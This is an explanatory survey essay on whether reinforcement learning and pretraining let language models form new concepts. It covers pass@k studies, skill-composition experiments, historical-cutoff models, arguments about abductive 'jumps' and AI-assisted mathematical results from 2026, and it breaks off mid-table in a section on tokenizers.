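To find out what a model can do with many tries, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Sampling exactly k answers gives a noisy estimate. They therefore sample a larger number n, count the correct answers c, and calculate for each problem:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. With ten answers, two of them correct, and k = 3, the fraction is 56/120, so pass@3 is 53%. The final figure is the average over all problems.

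A trained model can be ahead at small k and behind at large k. In an invented test with 100 problems, let the base model have a 5% chance of solving each one per try. Let the trained model have a 50% chance on 80 of them and no chance on the other 20:

| k | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 40% |
| 16 | 56% | 80% |
| 32 | 81% | 80% |
| 256 | 100% | 80% |

This is the pattern that Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found in mathematics, programming and questions about images. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

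| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single try, but the trained model solved fewer problems in 256 tries than the base model did. Yue and colleagues also found that a base model, given enough tries, solved 23 of the 30 questions in a mathematics contest. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, a trained model solved 20, and its base model solved 19 of those 20.

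Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. The researchers read the base model's reasoning on 25 grade-school problems that it solved less than 5% of the time. For 24 of them, at least one correct answer had sound reasoning. The base model also gave fairly high probabilities to the words of the trained model's answers, although that test covered only two problems.

Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning methods don't take a model beyond what its base model could already do. Distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, outperformed the base model at both small and large k. This fits the sampling argument, since those solutions come from outside the model being trained.

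AlphaZero learned chess concepts by reinforcement learning from random weights, so the method can create features on its own. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference between AlphaZero and language models to the number of possible moves. A text can continue in so many ways that random exploration would almost never earn a reward. A language model therefore needs pretraining to find any correct answers, but pretraining also keeps it near the kinds of answer it already produces.

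Longer training might change the result. ProRL, a 2025 study by Mingjie Liu and colleagues, trained a model for much longer than usual. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) reports ProRL's claim that the trained model could solve some problems that the starting model had failed even with extensive sampling. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) also describes a model given prolonged training. Its starting model did badly even on simple algebra and arithmetic, partly because it didn't follow the required format, and training fixed this. On harder tasks, including some puzzles and games, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. The starting model had also learned from the solutions of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, so the comparison doesn't isolate what pretraining supplied.

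Ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to settle this dispute. In a blog post, Lifan Yuan and colleagues object that the pass@k evidence holds only for tasks the base model already does well. If a base model solves 69% of the problems in 256 tries, there is limited room for new solutions. Researchers also don't know exactly what the pretraining data contained, so they can't tell whether a solution is new.

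### Composing f and g

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided both problems by inventing skills for a model to learn, each a function that changes a string of letters. In a made-up example, f reverses a string and g doubles its first letter, so g(f(abc)) is "ccba". The model first learned the individual functions through ordinary next-token training, without seeing any compositions. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for correct answers to composed problems.

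The model learned to solve compositions it had never seen, including chains of more than two functions. The skill also transferred to a different task if the model already knew that task's individual operations. Next-token training on the same data produced none of these results. Reinforcement learning on single functions didn't produce them either. It made the model better at those functions but not at combining them.

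*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) reused 24 of these functions. The model sees their names and an input but not their definitions, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier. The paper attributes the success of reinforcement learning on unfamiliar problems to recombining such modules. Composing known functions doesn't extend span, so the model's gain was the ability to combine them without help.

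Other experiments suggest that a model needs some examples of combining skills before reinforcement learning can improve its ability to combine them. *Select and Improve* (2026) used problems in finite fields, which include arithmetic modulo 113, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 112. A model that could solve the individual parts, but had no examples of chaining them, gained nothing from reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. After supervised training that included two-part chains, the same reinforcement learning produced large gains. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result and doesn't resolve the difference.

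How well models combine skills also depends on how the skills fit together. In *OMEGA* (2025), models trained on pairs of mathematical skills often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but almost always failed problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports much better results for programs that simulate moving objects, and suggests that merging two pieces of code is easier than finding new reasoning that connects two mathematical ideas.

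Even within one task, some combinations are harder to learn than others. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. The trained model could handle more numbers than it had trained on and expressions with unfamiliar structures. It learned balanced expressions such as (3 + 5) × (7 − 2) before deeper, lopsided ones. Expressions with most of the operations on the right, such as 2 + (3 × (5 + 7)), remained difficult.

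### Does the model need every component first?

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biographies of fictional people, connected by 39 relations such as "spouse" and "child". A model with 1.5 billion weights memorized some of the facts and had to read others in the prompt. The two component skills were answering questions from memory and answering them from the prompt, and the combined task required both. For example, a question might ask for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's chief editor. The prompt names the editor, but the model has to remember who the business partner is.

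The researchers used three kinds of test question. Some followed a chain of relations that the model had practised, and others put practised relations into a new chain. The third kind included a relation, such as "advisor", that had never appeared in a training question:

| Training | Practised chains | New chains | New relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, both component skills | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
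| The same, then reinforcement learning on the combined task | 73.1% | 60.9% | 50.9% |
| Supervised, combined task only | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |
| Supervised, component skills and combined task together | 80.1% | 62.9% | 43.3% |

Reinforcement learning used 12,800 combined questions, while supervised training on the combined task alone used about 181,000. Reinforcement learning more than doubled the score on new relations for a model with both component skills. It helped little for a model with only one of those skills, or for a model that had practised a small part of the combined task, even though that last model started with about the same score as the model with both skills. Having both component skills therefore predicted the benefit of reinforcement learning better than the starting score did.

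Cheng and colleagues also measured pass@k for k up to 512. The model with both component skills stayed well ahead of its starting version, so its gain wasn't just greater reliability on questions it could already answer. For a model that had already had supervised training on the combined task, the lead from reinforcement learning disappeared by about k = 32, as Yue and colleagues would predict.

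The last row of the table weakens the claim that only reinforcement learning can join the skills, because a suitable mixture of supervised examples came fairly close. The paper's figures also disagree in places; for example, one table gives 7.8% instead of 18.4% for the combined task with new relations. But in three repeated runs, starting with the component skills still gave better results on new relations, with 48.8% after reinforcement learning compared with 31.5% when starting with the combined task. With a small Llama model, starting with the component skills was again better for new relations but worse for the other two kinds of question.

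Among questions that the model with both component skills got wrong both before and after reinforcement learning, failures to remember a fact rose from 14% to 70% of the errors. The model had learned to connect the two sources, so its memory became the main obstacle. Although "advisor" was new to the training questions, the model had probably learned the word's meaning in pretraining. The experiment therefore shows a new combination of skills that uses much vocabulary the model already had.

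### Shortcuts in a language with known pretraining

Abdulsalam and colleagues removed the uncertainty about pretraining by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language with 20 letters and rules for replacing them. A rule that turns "b" into "dff", for example, lets the model expand "b" to "dff" or contract "dff" to "b". The pretraining data consisted of random chains of these single steps.

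During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long string to a single letter, using at most 256 tokens. On the harder problems, even the shortest solution made of single steps exceeded this limit, so the model needed valid shortcuts. For example, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", then "bae" becomes "bc" and then "a", so the model can replace "bae" with "a" in one step.

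With 1,024 tries per problem, the base model solved 63% of the problems at the easiest of five levels, 19% at the second, 6% at the third, and none at the fourth or fifth. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems from the hardest levels within 16 tries.

The model first became better at the original steps. Shortcuts started to spread after about 5,000 rounds of training, and by about 12,500 rounds they outnumbered single steps. By the end, the model was mostly reusing shortcuts from earlier in training. It had in effect built a library like DreamCoder's, but stored in its weights and without written definitions.

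Abdulsalam and colleagues compared GRPO with training the model only on its own correct answers. That method improved faster at first but then levelled off. The reward depends only on the format and the final letter, so a correct answer can contain invalid steps, which imitation copies. GRPO also uses the wrong answers, so it discourages steps that are more common in wrong answers than in correct ones.

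Whether the model developed shortcuts depended on how the single steps were ordered in the pretraining data. If contractions rarely followed one another, it never reliably developed shortcuts, and adding more contractions without putting them in sequence made little difference. The model could develop shortcuts without prior examples of them, but it needed some training on chains of steps.

A similar experiment trained Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, to simplify logic circuits. The researchers disguised the logic gates as unfamiliar symbols and gave the model examples of single simplifications. They tested it on problems too long to solve one step at a time, with 40 problems at each of four levels. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems at the respective levels within 16 tries, while its starting version rarely solved any in 1,024. On seven of nine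 circuits, it also correctly used a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required. The shortcut replaces "X or (Y xor Y)" with X, since "Y xor Y" is always false. Qwen's pretraining data presumably covered logic, and the model may have recognized some of the disguised gates, so the experiment with the small model is a cleaner test.

Like DreamCoder's library functions, the shortcuts did not change the span. But with only 256 tokens available, a shorter description determined whether the model solved a problem.

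### Training when every reward is zero

Most of the problems in the artificial language were easy enough for the model to earn some rewards from the start. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) studies a task on which a model earned none. The task was to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped network to the tip of one branch, in a network with ten branches of ten nodes each. A model with 1.5 billion weights never produced a correct path, so it learned nothing from ordinary reinforcement learning.

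The researchers then tried three methods meant for tasks with rare rewards. The first scores each step by having the model continue from it several times, but those attempts all failed too. The second uses another model to score the steps. Even when that scoring model could often solve the task, the model being trained didn't learn it, and its answers often degenerated into repetition. The third trains the model to get at least one of several answers right, but it was unstable and also failed.

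Adding easier problems worked without any change to the training method. When half of the networks had five branches of five nodes, the model learned to solve the large ones as well. But some easier problems didn't help. When the easier networks had only two branches, the model learned to check two branches and stop. When their branches had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never practised backtracking. Mixing all the sizes worked, so the researchers didn't need to know in advance which ones would help.

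In a related test, Prakash and Buvanesh found that after reinforcement learning only on the five-by-five networks, a model solved about 65% of the ten-by-ten ones. This is strong evidence that the base model's samples don't permanently limit what it can learn, at least when a trainer can supply suitable easier problems.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) applies a related idea to general reasoning. It uses pass@k to find problems near the limit of a model's ability, provides guidance from a teacher, and then returns to reinforcement learning. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for several model families. Part of the improvement may have come from the teacher's knowledge, as in distillation.

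### Predicting what training will do

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that the studies disagree because their models started in different states. Qu proposes two measurements to make before reinforcement learning:

```
support  = pass@K, for the largest K that is affordable
coverage = the model's success rate on the operation it does worst,
           among all the operations that the problem needs
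```

To measure coverage, the tester tells the model which operation to perform, so it doesn't have to plan. If support and coverage are both high, reinforcement learning should mainly make existing solutions more reliable. If coverage is high but support is low, the model has to learn to combine operations it can already perform. If both are low, the model probably lacks an operation, and other training should come first.

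Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, ignoring any carry. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 23451 and then 53451. Each problem required a chain of two to four operations that included both F and G. The table shows pass@1 before and after reinforcement learning, with the results afterwards averaged over three runs:

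| Earlier supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed chains | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed chains | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed chains | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
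| F and G, then 300 mixed chains | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

Neither Qwen model improved, even though both could already perform the two operations. Gemma did improve, but Qu found that before reinforcement learning it had already solved six of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries. Those few successes were apparently enough for reinforcement learning to start working. In this experiment, models improved only if they could already occasionally solve the kind of problem they were training on.

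Coverage was less informative. The models in the third row scored close to zero when asked to perform G by itself, yet they used G correctly in some chains. The test had classified a skill as missing when the model could use it in context. Qu accepts that the experiments don't show that coverage improves predictions based on support alone. Still, 100 mixed chains were enough for models that already knew G and not for those that didn't, so knowing the parts seems to make it cheaper to teach the combination. (The models that knew G had also received more training in total.)

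Results are worse when a task seems to need an operation that the model hasn't practised. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained models on basic skills for organizing data, then tested them on a harder structure that also required splitting a set of points along a chosen dimension. Training on the basic skills helped only slightly, and training directly on the harder task helped much more. *OMEGA* and *RL Grokking Recipe* both found that scores stayed near zero on most problems that needed a new kind of solution. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, these problems included predicting motions that repeat perfectly, which would require a model to discover a new regularity.

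Qu also describes a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues, who divided mathematical problem solving into planning, carrying out the plan, and checking the result. Reinforcement learning mostly made models more reliable at carrying out solutions they had already learned. Poor planning limited them on less familiar problems, and the study called this limit a "coverage wall".

These failures don't prove that the missing operations were primitives. Splitting points along a dimension, for example, could be a combination of comparing and sorting, which a language model can already do. Whether a task needs a new operation or a new combination of existing ones depends partly on how researchers divide it up. Most of the tests also used small models with limited training, so they can't establish what a much larger run would produce.

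### Features before and after training

Behaviour alone can't show whether a trained model has formed new features or learned to use old ones differently. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) uses one fixed sparse autoencoder to describe a model's internal activity before and after training. It concludes that short training mainly strengthens formatting and other patterns that bring out existing abilities, and that longer training can also modestly improve reasoning.

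The same paper tests what a small mathematics model could do before this training. The test used 29 grade-school problems that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token, but that the trained model got right. When the researchers sampled from the base model instead, it solved 24% of them on one try and all 29 within 64 tries.

Using a fixed autoencoder makes the two sets of features easy to compare, but it biases the comparison. The autoencoder can describe new activity only as a mixture of its existing features or as an unexplained remainder, so the method is better at detecting changes in old features than at identifying new ones.

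Cheng and colleagues recorded internal activity at the last token of each question and plotted the main differences in two dimensions, without using an autoencoder. Supervised training on the component skills moved the activity for memory questions and prompt questions in different directions. Reinforcement learning kept the two apart, and activity for the combined questions ended up close to both. In the model trained only on the combined task, all three types stayed together. This suggests that reinforcement learning used a distinction that supervised training had already created, although averages in two dimensions can't identify individual features.

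These comparisons, like Shone and Dunlap's work on fine-tuning, mostly suggest that models reuse existing features. But none of them involved a model whose new skill was as well documented as the shortcuts in the artificial language. Abdulsalam and colleagues know exactly what their small model saw in pretraining and roughly when each shortcut first appeared. Comparing the model's neurons before and after a shortcut appeared would test more directly whether a new shortcut comes with a new feature.

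## Whether models reach concepts absent from their training data

Nobody can check a large model's training data as fully as Abdulsalam and colleagues could check their small model's, so an idea that looks new may come from a forgotten paper. To reduce this doubt, researchers can train a model only on text from before a certain date and test it on later discoveries, or give a current model an unsolved problem.

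### What a 1911 cutoff would test

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known test of the first kind. Researchers would train a language model on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), which summarizes a feature in *Nature*, reports that Hassabis proposed this as a test of general intelligence at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

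A training cutoff of 1906 would test whether a model can form the central physical idea of general relativity much better than a cutoff of 1911. In 1907, Einstein realized that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity. This led him to the equivalence principle, under which no experiment inside a small closed room can distinguish gravity from acceleration. He published the idea in a review article soon afterwards, and in 1911 he used it to predict how much the sun bends starlight. A model trained on everything up to 1911 would therefore already have the idea in its data, though it would still have to find the right equations, which took Einstein four more years.

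Someone other than the developers should also choose the discovery, because developers who know the target can keep adjusting the data and prompts until the model produces it.

### Talkie, a model from 1930

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (April 2026) presented a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They knew of no larger model of this kind. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on text from the web.

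One of their tests was whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program. The prompt contained a few randomly chosen Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 tries at each new problem. The models trained on old text did far worse than the modern ones, though they improved slowly with size. All their correct programs were either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples.

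The most interesting success involved a cipher that moves every letter five places along the alphabet. Given the encoding function, Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. But the encoding function contains only three plus or minus signs, so a program that copied it and flipped one at random would be right a third of the time. AM also made this kind of edit to its LISP definitions, without understanding what the edits meant.

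The second test measured how surprising later history was to the model. The researchers took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* and calculated, for each one:

```
surprise = −log₂ P(description) / length in bytes
```

The surprise score is a description length in bits per byte, with Talkie as the reference machine. If two 100-byte descriptions score 1.2 and 1.5, the second takes 30 more bits, so Talkie assigns it a probability about a billion times lower. Scores rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

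Later events were thus harder, but not impossible, for Talkie to describe. But the measure doesn't separate new concepts from new names. A sentence about an election can be surprising only because the winner's name wasn't in the model's training data. Running the same descriptions through the modern twin would help show how much of the pattern comes from the cutoff.

The writer Sloan (2026), in *Talkie and Claude (no, the other one)*, suggests a fairer target than relativity, which is Claude Shannon's discovery in the late 1930s that electric circuits can carry out the logic George Boole published in the 19th century. Two switches in a row let current through only if the first *and* the second are closed, while two side by side let it through if one *or* the other is. Circuits and Boole's logic had both been described in print long before 1931, so Shannon's discovery was the connection between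 them.

Sloan asked Talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to Boole's logic. It answered that they did not, because logic does not depend on anything electrical. The question had already named the two things to connect, which was most of Shannon's idea. Still, this was one question to a model with no training in long chains of reasoning, and Sloan doesn't treat it as a fair test.

### A physics model from before 1900

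According to 张, the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900, hoping it would produce quantum mechanics and both of Einstein's theories of relativity. Hla described observations to the model, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. Einstein explained this effect in 1905 by proposing that light carries energy in separate packets. One of the model's answers came close, suggesting that light breaks up into many independent pulses. Usually, the model failed and produced plausible imitations of old physics writing.

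Even the good answer is hard to judge, because Isaac Newton had argued that light consists of particles, so the general idea was available to any model trained on older physics. Einstein added a precise rule that the energy of each packet is proportional to the light's frequency. An answer without something like that rule could be repeating Newton's idea.

Hla's prompts also revealed much of the answer. For general relativity, they included a version of Einstein's thought experiment about an elevator accelerating through space, which contains most of the equivalence principle. A model card, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, describes a version of Hla's model that was trained with reinforcement learning to explain why certain observations contradict 19th-century physics. That training requires scoring the explanations, and if the scores depend on modern physics, they give the model information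 about the right answer.

### Leakage, hints and size

Later text can get into these models' training data by accident. Libraries record the wrong date for a book, or a new edition of an old book adds an introduction. Levine and colleagues used a program to filter out such documents, but Talkie still learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. An earlier version with 7 billion weights learned about Roosevelt's presidency. Talking to a model doesn't always reveal what it has learned. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that the chat version of Talkie described a second world war as unlikely.

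Modern knowledge can also leak into the chat version through post-training. Its developers took the first post-training examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then used one current Claude model to judge its answers and another to hold conversations with it. They accept that this gave it some modern habits. For example, the 7-billion-weight version talked in lists after reinforcement learning.

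Hla's project had a similar problem. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the model card for a cleaner version with 3.29 billion weights, mentions that the standard base model's 22 billion training tokens include some text from after 1900. The reinforcement-learning version lists a base model trained on the same number of tokens, so it may well have the same flaw.

Leaked text and helpful prompts could explain a success, but nearly all the results so far are failures, so the small size of the models is a more serious problem. Talkie has less than a tenth as many weights as GPT-3, a model from 2020, and nobody would expect a modern model of Talkie's size to do original physics either. Talkie's training data is also poor, because software had to read the text from scanned pages. In controlled tests, models trained on the raw scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained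 on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. A failure by such a model would be more informative, but the model would still be much less capable than those that solved open problems in 2026.

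### Zahavy's argument that language models can't jump

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that size isn't the main obstacle. In January 2026, Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, used general relativity as a case study and borrowed a division of reasoning from the philosopher Charles Peirce:

```
deduction:   rule + case     →   result
induction:   case + result   →   rule
abduction:   rule + result   →   case, or a new rule
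```

If rain wets the street and it has rained, it follows by deduction that the street is wet. Induction is inferring the rule that rain wets the street from many days when it did. Abduction is inferring from a wet street that it has probably rained. In science, abduction can also mean inventing a rule that would explain something puzzling.

Zahavy argues that Einstein couldn't have reached general relativity by induction, because Newton's theory had almost no errors to correct. Newton's theory requires an object's resistance to acceleration to be proportional to the pull of gravity on it, and experiments had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. The one known anomaly was a slight drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an undiscovered planet called Vulcan. Training a system to reduce its prediction errors would therefore not have moved it towards a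 new theory of space and time.

Deduction couldn't supply the theory either, since it only draws conclusions from existing axioms. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed an abductive "jump" from experience to new axioms, and that he made it by imagining the physical sensation of falling or accelerating. A language model has no such sensations, so Zahavy considers it structurally incapable of the jump. He proposes giving AI systems simulated worlds in which they can act and see what happens.

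Zahavy concedes that a language model could plausibly carry out other steps, such as deriving general relativity from the assumptions Einstein had in 1915. Zahavy also concedes that a model might notice the conflict between Maxwell's equations, which fix the speed of light, and Newton's idea of a single universal time.

An experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, and colleagues supports part of the argument. They trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. 张 reports that the model learned something useful about the orbits, but that when the researchers tried to extract a law of gravity from it, they got a different wrong law for each system. DreamCoder, by contrast, found a general inverse-square law in numerical data. It searched for short programs that fitted the data exactly, whereas training a network only to predict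 orbits puts less pressure on it to use one law for all of them. The failure may therefore come more from how the network learned than from an inability to represent the law.

The lack of prediction errors also does not fully support Zahavy's argument, because something other than error can drive a search for concepts. AM had no data to fit and no errors to reduce, yet it arrived at prime numbers because its heuristics rewarded extreme cases. Newton's theory left the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as an unexplained coincidence, and a system that preferred theories with fewer coincidences would have had a reason to investigate it. Zahavy replies that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Reaching it took years of more complicated mathematics, and a system that valued simplicity might have settled for explaining Mercury's orbit with an unseen planet, Vulcan.

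This is a good reply, but it describes a search problem. Language could express the equivalence principle, since Zahavy explains it in a few sentences of English. If a language model in 1906 had failed to find the principle, the limit would have been the model's ability to search for it.

The Ruffian, a newsletter sympathetic to Zahavy, makes a suggestion that leads to a similar conclusion. Great scientists often held deep convictions that guided their research, such as Michael Faraday's religious belief that nature's forces must be connected. On this view, convictions are search heuristics, which a programmer could write down or a model could learn from reading Faraday. Physical experience may still help generate hypotheses. Sloan notes that Shannon spent a lot of time with real, tangled circuits. But neither example shows that text alone could never lead to the same idea.

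Zahavy wrote specifically about physics but held that mathematics needs jumps of its own, so the later mathematical results are relevant to the broader claim.

### Counterexamples in old vocabulary

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On a square grid with spacing 1, each point has at most four neighbours at that distance. If the spacing is 1/5, a point far from the edge has 12, eight of them because 3² + 4² = 5². Finer grids with carefully chosen spacings do slightly better, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better than these grids. An OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May 2026.

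张 reports that Mullainathan regards the result as real conceptual progress, because the model introduced some small new abstractions and did not reach the result by brute force. But it also combined ideas that were already in the mathematical literature, and Mullainathan doesn't think it resembles Einstein's kind of discovery.

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerned maps made of polynomials. Here is a simple one in two dimensions:

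```
(x, y)  →  (x + y², y)
```

The polynomial map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) can be undone by another polynomial map, which sends (x, y) to (x − y², y). The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas or volumes near each point, and for the first map it equals 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original. In July 2026, a counterexample showed this to be false in three or more dimensions. 爱范儿's *AI提不出下一个“王的猜想”* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes the counterexample as very short and credits Anthropic's Fable 5 with helping a mathematician find it.

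Anyone can check a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture by multiplying out the determinant and finding two points that the map sends to the same place. Terence Tao made this point in *A Digestion of the Jacobian Conjecture Counterexample*, adding that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the counterexample. It has a short description and uses only addition and multiplication, which mathematicians had known for centuries, but no one found it for 87 years. Finding it may have required a new idea, even though the counterexample itself doesn't contain one.

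Two later results also answered questions in existing terms. In November, OpenAI released a proof that multiplying two large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. In December, Anthropic released a five-page paper by Claude on the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space maps some smaller subspace into itself, and Claude built one that doesn't. Mathematicians had already defined this kind of operator, so the counterexample is a new object of a familiar type.

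### The ideas in the Riemann proof

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the "non-trivial" zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. It implies the tightest possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge and Claude proved it, along with a generalization. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge is a serious number theorist who works at Anthropic, and that he released the proof only as code for the proof checker Lean.

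Alpöge did describe the main idea in an announcement, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes at length. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a related problem about curves. A polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, counting repeated roots as often as they repeat. If each of N points is a root repeated m times, then

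```
N × m ≤ d,   so   N ≤ d/m
```

If a polynomial of degree 1,000 has a tenfold root at every point of interest, there are at most 100 such points. Stepanov got good bounds by constructing polynomials with highly repeated roots.

Mathematicians differentiate a polynomial to check that a root is repeated. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation, so the method was hard to transfer to the primes. The new proof imitates repeated roots with theta lifts, a standard tool that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift in a chain stands in for one repetition. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts for a weighted count of the primes and their powers up to X, so a count up to a million would use a thousand lifts. Alpöge identified this as the step that would astonish other mathematicians.

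The proof combines known tools in a new way and also constructs new objects. Alpöge describes some of the ideas in an earlier, simpler setting as new. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide, covers both the new objects and the published results the proof relies on, but it still takes thirteen statements from the Lean code without proving them. Humphries (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra Solves a Historical Mystery*, wrote four days after the announcement that human experts had yet to understand the proof, so any judgement of how original its ideas are is provisional.

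Alpöge contributed substantially. By his account, he was already trying to combine two different ideas from the simpler setting, and he guided the work to the right analogue. Claude then went far ahead of him. His timeline runs from 6 October, when OpenAI announced a version of Stepanov's method based on determinants, to 16 November. OpenAI posted hundreds of manuscripts by one of its models on 6 October, so the proof probably builds on an idea from another AI system. If so, one system's output became another's starting material, as in Haase's cycle of discovery, though a mathematician had to recognize that it was useful.

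Few people expected a proof so soon. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters on the website Metaculus expected one in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 shortly before the announcement.

### When a combination counts as a new concept

Someone who believes that pretraining fixes a model's vocabulary could accept all of these proofs and say that they only recombine old concepts. This is true of the Riemann proof in a strict sense. Rubinstein confirmed that its theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean allows new definitions and types of object only under rules its designers fixed in advance, so everything in the proof is built from those axioms and rules.

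But the same is true of any human idea that mathematicians have written in Lean, including some that took centuries to develop. If every combination of old concepts counts as old, no proof in Lean could contain a new concept, whether a person or a model wrote it. Tests with historical text have the same limitation, because a model that connected circuits with logic would state the connection in words it already had. Its success wouldn't refute Fodor's argument that learning can't add expressive power.

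A more useful standard is whether naming a combination makes other things shorter to state or easier to find. AM's primes met this standard, as did Shannon's translation between circuits and logic, which engineers could then use to design any switching circuit. It is too early to judge the chain of theta lifts, but it would be a new concept in the fullest sense if mathematicians began to use it for other problems.

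The original proof ran to about 17 million lines. Five days after its release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version that proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Some of the reduction may come from tidier code, so line counts alone don't show how much came from better concepts.

The 2026 mathematical results do count against the weaker claim that a model can reach only ideas close to those in its training text. Nobody had written down a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis for a model to copy. However, people had already stated each problem precisely, and a person or a computer could check a proposed answer. Einstein had no such statement of what he was looking for. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models can find new ways to reach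 a known goal than that they can decide which question to ask.

They also can't show which stage of training made the difference. The experiments on composing skills suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine operations it already knows, and current models get a lot of that training in mathematics. Historical models could help because researchers can control what goes into pretraining. If a much larger Talkie learned to reason through reinforcement learning on problems from before 1931, and then found Shannon's connection without a prompt naming both halves, pretraining on the modern web couldn't be the explanation. Researchers would still have to rule out leaked text, since a single leaked sentence could state the connection.

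## Tokenizers and architectures as remaining fixed primitives

Talkie and its modern twin learned from different text, but their developers chose the design of both networks before training began. Every language model needs someone to choose its list of tokens, the number and type of layers, the arithmetic each layer performs, and the measure of error that training reduces. Training then changes only the weights. Some systems search for new architectures, but people still choose most of them. The list of tokens and the architecture are the closest things a network has to the primitives of a symbolic program.

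### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Early translation networks typically chose from a list of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words, so they couldn't write any word outside it. In *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) removed this limit with byte-pair encoding, which they adapted from data compression. The algorithm starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new one.

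Suppose the text contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. (This is Sennrich and colleagues' own example, without the symbol they add to mark the end of a word.) The letters "e" and "s" are neighbours nine times, and so are "s" and "t". No other pair is as common, so the method merges the first of these two and counts again:

| Pair merged | Occurrences | New symbol | Symbols in the whole text |
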